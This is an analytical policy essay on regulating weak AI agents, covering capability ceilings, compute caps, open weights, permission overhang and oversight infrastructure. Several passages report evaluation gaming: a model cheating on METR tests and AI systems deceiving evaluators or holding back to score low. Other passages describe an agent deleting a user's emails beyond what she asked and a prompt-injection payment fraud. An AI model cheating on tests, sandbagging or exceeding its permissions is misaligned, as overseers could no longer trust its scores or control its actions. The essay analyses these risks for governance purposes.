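One firm's copy of an office assistant may have six months of notes on how that firm's suppliers, software and managers behave, while another firm's copy has none. The first will be better at its job, and an assessor who tested a fresh copy has tested neither of them. Notes can also make an agent worse, for example if it records a mistaken rule and follows it for months. So if assessors judge 100,000 copies by testing one, their result becomes less reliable the longer the copies are in use.

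### Gains within the weak range and gains past it

After most of the improvements described so far, a weak agent is still weak. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent still failed half of its repairs. Sol's score of 38.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was still below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, although Sol is a frontier model and is weak only at these games. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 in an elaborate scaffold did better on a set of short programming problems than GPT-4 did with only a few worked examples, but GPT-4 is also a weak model. None of this evidence shows an agent at GPT-4's level reaching expert level across a broad range of tasks without new weights.

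Astra's 99.9 per cent does pass a human standard. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. However, the comparison group was about 500 members of the general public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, and Astra was already strong.

Gains within the weak range can matter a great deal, particularly when many copies are running. As calculated earlier, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time needs about 113,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of completing a 100-step task. If a better scaffold raises the success rate per step to 97 per cent, each attempt has a 4.8 per cent chance of success (0.97^100), and the agent needs only 62 attempts for the same 95 per cent chance. At the same hourly prices, the cost falls from at least $45,000 to between $25 and $105. The agent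 would still fail about 19 attempts in 20, so an assessor who looked at single attempts would probably still call it weak.

Replacing the model is the most direct way to move an agent past expert level, and its effect depends on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tried their original and improved scaffolds with three models on the software repairs:

| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
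|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 made no useful difference in the original scaffold but added 9.5 points in the improved one. An assessor who had tested the new model only in the old scaffold would have concluded that the replacement was harmless and missed most of the two changes' combined effect.

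None of these three models brought the agent to expert level, but the leading models of 2026 are much stronger, and connecting one to an existing scaffold may take only a change of settings. The agent then keeps its tools, its notes and the permissions it has collected. The customer may not have chosen the change, because a company that hosts the model behind an office assistant can redirect requests to a different model, as OpenAI did with some GPT-4o conversations.

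## Can a ceiling on capability be checked and kept?

A capability ceiling is a level of skill that permitted agents may not exceed. To enforce one, a regulator has to measure skill well enough to tell whether an agent is above the ceiling, and keep doing so as models improve.

### Measuring an uneven agent

A single limit is hard to set because agents' abilities are so uneven. Aguirre points out that current systems can speak 50 languages and read a book in seconds, which no human expert can do. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of furniture assembly from photographs on which AI models scored 28 per cent as recently as November 2025. Their scores reached 80 per cent in September 2026.

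A ceiling on an agent's best skill would forbid almost every existing model, while a ceiling on average skill would permit an agent that is expert at virology but mediocre at nineteen other tasks. A workable rule probably needs a limit on general skill and separate limits on a few dangerous skills.

Even within one field, the result depends on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short security tasks and on the simulated 32-step attack described earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they could not keep a long plan going. The difference matters for a ceiling because a better scaffold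 might quickly fix the second problem.

Time horizons reduce performance to a single number, but that number can depend heavily on how the assessor scores the test. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, in June. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as raising its score by exploiting faults in the test or by using forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The estimated 50 per cent horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

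| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

If the ceiling were 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the agent can do the work, but getting around a restriction is also a skill that a regulator has reason to care about. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

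Measurement should be easier for weak agents. Much of the uncertainty about Sol came from the longest tasks, and once METR excluded the cheating, it had no data for several of them. A ceiling for weak agents would fall among shorter tasks, which are easier to create and check. But some error would remain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI programming model that was also too capable to count as weak, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The true horizon could therefore have been more than twice the estimate.

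### Scores that come out too low

A ceiling gives a developer that wants permission to sell an agent a reason to prefer a low score, whereas developers usually want their models to score well. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by testing the agent with few tools, a small computing budget or instructions that suit the model badly. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much the scaffold alone can change a result. Testers can also underestimate a model by accident. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not look for the setup in which each did best.

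A model may also score below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Aguirre reports that AI systems have, in some circumstances, deliberately deceived evaluators about their capabilities. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR did not report that Sol had held back, and Sol's cheating seems to have been aimed at scoring higher.

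An assessor cannot tell from the score alone whether a model failed on purpose or because the task was too hard, but the model's written reasoning may reveal which. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning, and METR approves of the company's practice of not training its models on the content of their reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. METR also warns that a later model with far fewer bad tendencies might only have learned to evade detection, and that tests before release could not rule this out.

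A weak agent would probably find it hard to fail a test on purpose without being noticed. It would have to recognise the test, work out which result was wanted and leave no sign of this in its reasoning. However, the test is meant to catch agents that are stronger than their makers claim, and these are the most able to hide their skill.

The safest approach is to treat any score as a minimum. The assessor would test the agent in the best scaffold available, with a generous budget and some fine-tuning on the task, and assume that customers will eventually get better results. The assessor would also need to be independent. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. It also says that the public should not treat the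 evaluation as formal oversight.

### How long a safety margin lasts

A regulator can allow for error and progress by setting the limit for approval well below the ceiling. Suppose the best permitted agent has a time horizon of h, the ceiling is C, and horizons double every T months. New models will reach the ceiling after

t = T × log₂(C / h)

If the agent's horizon is a quarter of the ceiling, C / h is 4 and the horizon reaches the ceiling after two doublings. How long that takes depends on which estimate of the doubling time is right. METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic were about four months, and METR's older estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

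The table also shows how far below the ceiling an agent must be for the margin to last a year. The last column assumes that the true horizon may be 2.16 times the estimate, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Doubling time | Time to close a fourfold gap | Margin that lasts a year | The same, allowing for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6 months | 17-fold | 37-fold |
| 4 months | 8 months | 8-fold | 17-fold |
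| 7 months | 14 months | 3.3-fold | 7-fold |

With a ceiling of eight hours and a doubling time of four months, a regulator that tests once a year could approve only agents with a measured horizon below about 28 minutes. That limit would rule out many useful products, so the regulator would face strong pressure to accept a smaller margin.

These figures describe successive new models. A released model's weights stay the same, so its horizon grows only through the enhancements covered in the previous section. The calculation shows how soon a developer will have a model above the ceiling to offer as an upgrade. If a regulator approves "the office assistant" whatever model runs inside it, the margin has to cover the whole trend. The margin can be much smaller if each new model needs its own approval, because it then has to cover only measurement error and later enhancements.

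The doubling times also come mainly from tests of leading models on software tasks. An agent's skill at negotiating or laboratory work may grow at a different rate, so a margin based on time horizons might not protect against an advance in its virology skill.

### When to test again

Testing an agent after every change would be impractical, since some customers add tools every week. METR's work on OpenAI's models suggests an alternative. After evaluating GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from rogue replication or automated AI research. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared, METR checked whether the new model was still an incremental development. It examined whether the model's time horizon was in line with the trend, and whether there were risky changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. METR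 concluded that the risk was still low.

A regulator could approve a weak agent in the same way, along with a range of changes described in advance. A minor update would need no new test, but switching to a different model or adding a tool for making payments would. This relies on someone reporting the change. A developer can report its own updates, but a customer who adds a new tool may not know the rule exists.

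The European Union's rules for modified models depend mostly on computation. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10^24 operations. The fine-tuning described earlier usually takes far less, and a better scaffold takes no training. Neither would make the customer a provider, even if it doubled the agent's capability.

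The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, and it requires their makers to assess and reduce those risks. It also requires a new assessment when a system for a high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants, is substantially modified. But an ordinary office assistant that runs on a smaller model could become much more capable without triggering either rule.

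### Computation caps as a backstop

Computation is easier to measure than skill. Aguirre would cap running speed at 10^20 operations a second and prohibit any model whose training takes more than 10^27 operations. Any cluster faster than 10^18 operations a second, the speed of roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would need the regular permission described earlier. He thinks regulators could enforce the caps without looking at what people do on ordinary computers, because only a few companies make these chips.

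The training cap is close to what the largest developers already use. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, which also finds that computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would go from Grok 4's level to the cap in about five months. Companies often keep the exact figures secret, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has already reached the cap.

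A cap at this level would do little to keep agents weak. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests into one score. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and each score has a margin of error of several points.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
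| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a quarter as much computation as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. Aguirre counts OpenAI's o3, which scored 147, as strong in intelligence, so Kimi K2.5 is probably strong too. Yet it used less than a hundredth of the capped amount of computation. It would easily qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour for low computation, and it even falls below the 10^25 operations at which he would start to require reports. The European threshold has the same weakness, since it covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5.

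Aguirre's way of counting computation might change this, because a model's total includes the computation used to train any larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Some efficient models would then have much higher totals, but a regulator would have to find out where their training data came from.

The gap will widen if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold reduction, based on a study from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, though it calls this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit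 that works on AI risk, estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year for 2023 to 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The older research covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. MIRI also includes later stages and measures how few resources developers need to match what others have already achieved, which is easier than achieving it first. A reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong argues that the estimate is still too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

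For a cap, the question is how soon an ability that takes 10^27 operations to train will take only 10^25, a hundredfold fall.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (median) | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

Even on the slowest estimate, a fixed cap would be useful for only a few years. Aguirre largely accepts this. He notes that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that if the same were true of the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not be useful for long. He proposes letting an international agency lower the cap.

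Lowering the compute threshold would bring many more developers under supervision. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, even if the threshold stays where it is, about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 will by 2030. At least 324 models had probably already passed 10^23 by May 2025. Compute thresholds may eventually fail altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that regulating computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

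A cap might also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more as models get larger. These were the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If that pattern holds, efficiency will grow more slowly once training runs stop growing. But Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent improvement comes from better data, which would help smaller models too. In any case, developers below the cap could keep adopting what larger developers have already discovered.

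A feedback loop in software could make the caps fail much sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the possibility that AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Capabilities could then grow very quickly without new hardware, and rules that had been adequate could soon fall short. Weak agents could hardly drive this loop by themselves, but stronger research systems could, and their discoveries would also improve the models behind permitted agents.

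Computation caps may still be a useful backstop against much stronger systems, but they cannot separate weak agents from expert ones, so a ceiling below expert level has to be based on tests of skill.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a regulator finds that an approved agent is more capable than it seemed, the regulator can order the company hosting the model to withdraw it. If people have already downloaded the weights, the regulator can tell websites to remove them and companies to stop using them, but copies will remain on private machines. AISI explains that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

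A regulator can lower the ceiling for future models, but not for models whose weights are already public. An assessor who approves the release of weights therefore has to allow for every tool and technique that people will discover later, which requires a larger margin below the ceiling than for a hosted model.

Public weights do make a ceiling easier to keep in one respect. AISI notes that they give users a model that the provider can't change or discontinue, so nobody can replace the model behind a company's assistant without the company knowing.

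Enforcing a ceiling also means dealing with published models that already exceed it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

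The lag also depends on the skill. AISI put the lag for cyberattacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven in October 2026. Both estimates measure how long ago a closed model was equally good, so they do not show how far ahead the newest closed models are. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

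Even an eight-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Once a model is public, anyone can put it in a free scaffold and have an agent above the ceiling. Companies that sell agents would still have to obey the law, and most customers would buy from them. But the rule would do little to stop criminals, or hobbyists who don't know about it. Controls on large clusters won't help much either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less.

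Governments could require tests before anyone publishes weights, but the leading open models come from several companies in China, so one country's rule would not be enough. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly leaves out open ones. The article also gives the counterargument that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

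### Whether competitors will stay below the line

Aguirre writes that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level". He considers AI's ability to improve itself the most important reason, but that ability is weak while agents remain well below expert level. Commercial pressure, which he also cites, still applies at that level, and a ceiling may even increase it.

The most valuable agents would be those just above the ceiling. Aguirre argues that companies won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool that makes a worker more productive, but will pay that much to replace the worker. An agent slightly too weak to do a job unsupervised still needs a person to check it, so a small gain in skill can save a whole salary. Every developer near the ceiling would therefore have a reason to use lenient tests, interpret the definitions narrowly and ask for a higher limit. Their customers would support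 them, especially if competitors abroad already had better agents.

The Future of Life Institute has little confidence in voluntary promises, because companies abandon them when keeping them means falling behind. If a law binds all competitors, a company that stays below the ceiling no longer loses business to one that exceeds it. The institute points out that people have banned powerful technologies before, including human cloning and biological weapons.

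Restraint on human cloning has succeeded so far. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, so cloning a person is probably feasible, but many countries forbid it and nobody has credibly shown that it has happened. However, few people wanted cloned children, and no industry lost much by giving them up. Aguirre similarly says that armies chose not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, and that the record of stopping major powers from developing something they strongly want "isn't great".

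Biological weapons are a worse precedent than the institute suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet government also believed its rivals were cheating, which made cheating seem necessary.

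An AI ceiling has some of the same problems. A very large training run is fairly easy to detect because it needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. An agreement on the largest models could therefore have better inspections than the weapons convention did. But a developer can build an expert-level agent from a much smaller model, a scaffold and some fine-tuning, using the same equipment as permitted developers. An inspector would have to test the agent itself, and a developer could cheat by hiding it.

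## What do systems built for weak agents hand to stronger ones?

If a ceiling on skill fails or governments raise it, the stronger agents that follow will take over the accounts, payment rights and software that companies set up for weaker ones. This is an infrastructure overhang, meaning access, permissions and systems built for weak agents that a stronger successor can use at once. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay, describes roughly the reverse problem, in which models already have the ability to do much more but lack a good enough scaffold.

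### How access builds up

The overhang grows because weak agents are useful. A company lets an assistant read its mail. When that goes well, the company lets it send mail, then update the supplier list, then pay invoices. Narrow permissions take time to set up, so people grant broader ones. Developers often give an agent administrator-level access so that it can do everything, according to Alibaba Cloud's documentation. Auth0's *Why AI agents need their own permission model* describes users who give an agent all their own access to customer records, which the agent then keeps for every task. Auth0 sells access-control software, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

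People also tire of approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a post in which Anthropic presents an automatic mode for Claude Code as "a safer way to skip permissions", so presumably many users were already skipping them.

When a company replaces the model behind an agent, the new model has all the old one's permissions on its first day, though getting good work out of it may take longer. Hepburn's *The three clock problem* describes how Lindy, a small company that builds AI assistants, moved from Anthropic's models to a cheaper one from DeepSeek. Lindy's founder said the move took about a hundred times more work than the team had expected, because they had to build tools to make the cheaper model behave. A stronger model would probably need less help.

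### Why risk can jump when permissions don't

Suppose a wholesaler gives its AI assistant one new permission a month. Everyday tasks take three steps, and the assistant gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, so it completes 73 per cent of these tasks and staff fix the rest. In month 20, it receives the last permission it needs to pay a new supplier on its own. A criminal then sends a message designed to make the assistant pay $200,000 to a fake supplier. Making that payment takes 40 steps across the mail, supplier list, order system and bank. In month 21, the company installs a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time.

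| Month | Permissions | Everyday tasks completed | Chance that the theft succeeds | Expected loss per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 73% | 0% | $0 |
| 20 | 20 | 73% | 1.5% | $3,000 |
| 21 | 20 | 97% | 67% | $134,000 |

The new model is about a third better at its job, but the expected loss is 45 times higher because small gains in reliability matter far more over 40 steps than over three. The company granted no new permission that month. A manager who reviewed the last permission in month 20 would have seen an agent that almost always failed at long tasks, and could reasonably have approved it.

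The table assumes that both models fall for the message, but a stronger model may be better at recognising fraud. If the old model fell for half of such messages and the new one for 5 per cent, the expected loss would still rise about 4.5-fold. The loss would rise unless the new model fell for no more than about 1 per cent. Ordinary accidents should become rarer, since the new model makes fewer mistakes. The danger comes from long, coordinated uses of the same access, whether a criminal directs them or the agent pursues a goal its owner didn't intend.

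### Protocols, identity, payments and hosting

By 2026, companies no longer had to build each connection for an agent themselves. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in November 2024, is a common format through which agents find and use outside tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, gives agents a common way to communicate, so that one can pass a task to another from a different company.

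Some systems also give agents their own identities. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, the documentation for a permissions system, recommends treating an agent as separate from the person it works for, so that a company can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that people extend their paid subscriptions to their agents by generating a digital pass that names the agent system, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date.

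Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy, and the merchant can check it. Rival standards also exist, and there is no clear winner yet, according to *Part 1*, by the newsletter tmlsinsights.

Hosting services keep agents running when the user's computer is off. Anthropic's Managed Agents, launched in 2026, is meant to cut the time needed to deploy an agent from weeks to hours, according to The Folio (2026). Shorter preparation also leaves people less time to consider what access the agent needs.

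### What 177,000 tools let agents do

Stein's study of public tools is the best available measure of how much access people have built for agents. He searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers, small programs that each offer agents one or more tools. He found 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after filtering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason and those that act on something outside the agent. People who checked samples agreed with the model's choices 81 per cent of the time.

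The number of public tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Tools that take actions made up 36 per cent of those published but came to dominate downloads. On servers from registered companies, the share of downloads going to these tools rose from 21 to 71 per cent, so hobbyists don't explain the trend.

Stein also estimated the stakes, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money and their employer's reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with far more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict. Servers that can make payments increased 34-fold over the same 13 months, from 47 to 1,578, about as fast as tools in general. Other high-stakes servers handle medication, tax filing, legal documents and drone navigation,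 but the tools usually do the less consequential parts of such occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

General-purpose tools matter most for the overhang. A tool that operates a web browser lets an agent do whatever it can work out how to do on any site it can reach, so a permission that was modest for a weak agent becomes broad for a stronger successor. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, by contrast, does the same thing whichever model uses it, although some models choose transfers better than others. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of those downloads were of servers that could act.

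Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and he warns that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. In one survey he cites, 68 per cent of those deploying agents still typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit would stop the 40-step theft, but companies will be tempted to raise it when a more reliable model arrives.

### Infrastructure that makes agents easier to govern

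People can build more infrastructure for agents without losing control of them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare an agent to a driver. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. The researchers argue that agents also need external systems that show who is responsible, shape what agents do and repair damage when something goes wrong.

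A service could link an agent to the person or company responsible for it, without necessarily making the name public. An identifier for each running copy would let investigators trace harm on several websites to the same agent, or helper agents to the one that created them. Certificates could state which tools an agent has or how much autonomy its owner allows.

Other systems would control what the agent does. An oversight layer would check its actions and send suspicious ones to a person or another program for approval. A website could give agents a separate entrance and close it during an emergency while people keep using the ordinary one. Rollbacks would undo an agent's actions afterwards, much as banks reverse fraudulent payments.

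Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people ignore warnings that come too often. They also note that easy rollbacks may make developers and users careless, because somebody else suffers the consequences of their mistakes, and that rollbacks can't undo physical injuries. Certificates can mislead too. In one study they cite, websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

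Many of the same systems also let agents do more. A verified identity makes an agent accountable, but it also makes a bank willing to deal with the agent.

| Infrastructure | What it serves | What may happen when a stronger model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and agent-to-agent protocols | Mostly reach | The new model can use every connection, and more of them together |
| Persistent hosting | Both, since the host can also log and stop agents | Longer unattended tasks become possible |
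| Identity and certificates | Both | The new model trades on its predecessor's good record |
| Payment systems | Both, since they also set limits and keep records | The spending limit stays the same, but the agent may use it more fully |
| Separate entrances for agents | Both | They still work if the agent doesn't use the human entrance |
| Oversight layers and incident reports | Oversight | Checks designed around clumsy mistakes may miss skilled misuse |
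| Rollbacks | Oversight | They still work wherever the action is reversible and someone notices in time |

Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks help a company even if nobody else adopts them. Identifiers and certificates help only when other services recognise them. Reach is easier to sell than oversight, so the parts that extend agents' reach will probably spread faster. Chan and colleagues also worry that AI companies may hesitate to let users limit activities the companies profit from.

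### How far to separate agents' markets from people's

Another way to limit what a successor inherits is to keep agents' dealings partly apart from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily events inside affect the world outside. Without a change of course, they expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident and be closely connected to the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to people, as the 2010 flash crash spread between markets.

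An agent completely separated from the human economy couldn't do useful tasks such as booking a hotel, so Tomašev and colleagues favour partial insulation. One option is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity in the market, a second automated layer would temporarily freeze accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

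Exchange controls would reduce the overhang directly. If the wholesaler's assistant could convert at most $5,000 a day, stealing $200,000 would take 40 days however capable the new model was, and somebody would probably notice. But a currency limits only payments, so it doesn't stop an agent from deleting files, leaking messages or changing a machine's settings.

Insulation is also hard to maintain because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, no single actor controls how connected the agent economy is. A company that lets its agents trade freely will win business from one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to allow it. Even inside an insulated market, a stronger model would have an advantage, since early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users.

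One part of the proposal could make the overhang worse. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have lasting identities that work across platforms, along with signed records of successful transactions. If a weak model earns a good reputation under such an identity and its owner then replaces it with a stronger one, the stronger model starts with trust based on the weaker model's record.

### What people learn from weak agents

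The main reply to the overhang argument is that using weak agents exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. In February 2026, an agent running in OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from a safety researcher's inbox, according to ZITADEL's *AI agents don't need to break in*. She had asked it only to suggest what to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the agent summarised it and lost that instruction. Whatever model it used, the agent did this task far worse than a competent human assistant would. Only emails were lost, and the incident showed that a limit that exists only in the conversation can disappear, so the account itself should block deletion, whether the agent is weak or strong.

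*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that tries to learn in this way. Its agents help scientists run large computations. They can read data and edit files in the user's own working folders without asking, but they need approval to submit any computation or make riskier changes elsewhere. The system records its failures, and its developers would relax approval for a type of action only with evidence that agents perform it reliably without correction.

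Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped start the group now called METR, made a broader version of the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that neglecting weak agents would leave easy improvements to be found in a rush later, when the stakes were higher. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On these rough numbers the trade breaks even, because the half day gained is worth as much as the day lost. He expected the extra time for policy to be worth more, and he thought agents built from readable steps were safer than equally capable single models.

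Christiano's argument is about designing agents, and it doesn't apply neatly to permissions. Improving agents early leaves fewer easy gains for later, whereas each permission granted early adds to what a successor inherits.

Experience with weak agents may also be a poor guide to strong ones. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expected developers to train later agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make the agents' work much harder to follow. METR's finding that the leading models of early 2026 still had to reason in ordinary language on hard problems partly supports Christiano. But a clean record can mislead even if the reasoning stays readable. If the wholesaler's old assistant had fallen for 40 fraudulent messages, the company would still have had about a 55 per cent chance of losing nothing. The managers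 might have concluded that the permissions were safe, when only the agent's incompetence had protected the company.

A company that reads its logs would see 40 attempted thefts and fix the problem, but one that counts only losses would see none. Gradual deployment is therefore a good way to find missing backups, careless permissions and weak controls, provided that people study near misses as well as accidents, but a poor way to establish that a stronger model will be safe with the same access. Banning weak agents wouldn't solve this either, because companies would have to build the infrastructure later, for stronger models and with less experience.

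### Permissions that end when the model changes

The most direct remedy is to make permissions expire when the model does. Auth0's *AI agents are not users* recommends that each agent's identity record include the version of the agent and, ideally, who is accountable for it. A company could build on such a record as follows:

1. The record names the exact model as well as the agent.
2. Each digital pass is valid only for that combination.
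3. Services compare the pass with the record at every request.
4. When the model changes, the record changes, and all the old passes stop working.
5. The owner tests the new model and restores its access in stages, starting with permission to read.

Tying an agent's permissions to its model requires no new science, but some current designs let an agent keep its identity when the model changes. AIdent's *Agent Fork Identity* describes a scheme in which a secret cryptographic key defines the agent, and advertises it as "Change the model — same identity". This helps with tracking an agent over time, and is harmless if permissions depend on the model as well as the key.

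The work of renewing permissions is a bigger obstacle. A company with 50 agents, 20 permissions each and three model changes a year would face 3,000 decisions a year, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each, and staff would soon approve everything without looking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests reducing the work by giving standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and applying stricter, changing conditions where the stakes are high. If only four permissions per agent needed a fresh decision, the work would fall to 50 hours. Withholding just the right to make payments would have stopped the theft from the wholesaler. However, the paper would let agents qualify for standing permissions through a reputation score, which would also have to be reset whenever the model changed.

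DataRobot's *Identity as a lifecycle, not a setting* argues that agents should have no standing permissions. A system would instead grant access for each task and withdraw it when the task ends. This prevents permissions from piling up, but the rules for granting access can still carry over to a stronger model. If a rule approves any payment that "the office assistant" requests, it will keep doing so when a stronger model takes over that role.

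All of this depends on knowing that the model has changed. The provider of a hosted model would have to attach a signed statement of which model handled each request. An owner who runs published weights could lie about which model they are using. If an agent uses a browser in which its owner is already logged in, the website's operator sees only the owner's account and may not know that an agent is using it. This last problem matters more as general-purpose tools become more common.

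Such checks are easier to build in early. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic, which accepts their claims without verification. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally made it unreachable worldwide. Providers have been slow to adopt a version that verifies these claims because so much already depends on the old one. The standards for agents' identities and payments are still unsettled, so their designers could require every pass to include the model's name before millions of services rely on passes without it.

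## Are ordinary people a good precedent for permitting general agents?

One argument for permitting weak agents compares them to people, who are general and autonomous but individually below expert level at nearly everything. Societies let billions of people act without a safety case, a kill switch or advance approval. Companies gave office staff passwords and payment rights long before they gave them to software, and mostly came to no harm. If this is acceptable, an agent less capable than most people should be acceptable too.

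The argument accepts that some people do serious harm. Murderers kill roughly 450,000 people in a typical year, about one in every 18,000, and theft and fraud are far more common. Societies survive because police, courts, locks and neighbours limit the harm, so on this view an agent only has to be as containable as a person.

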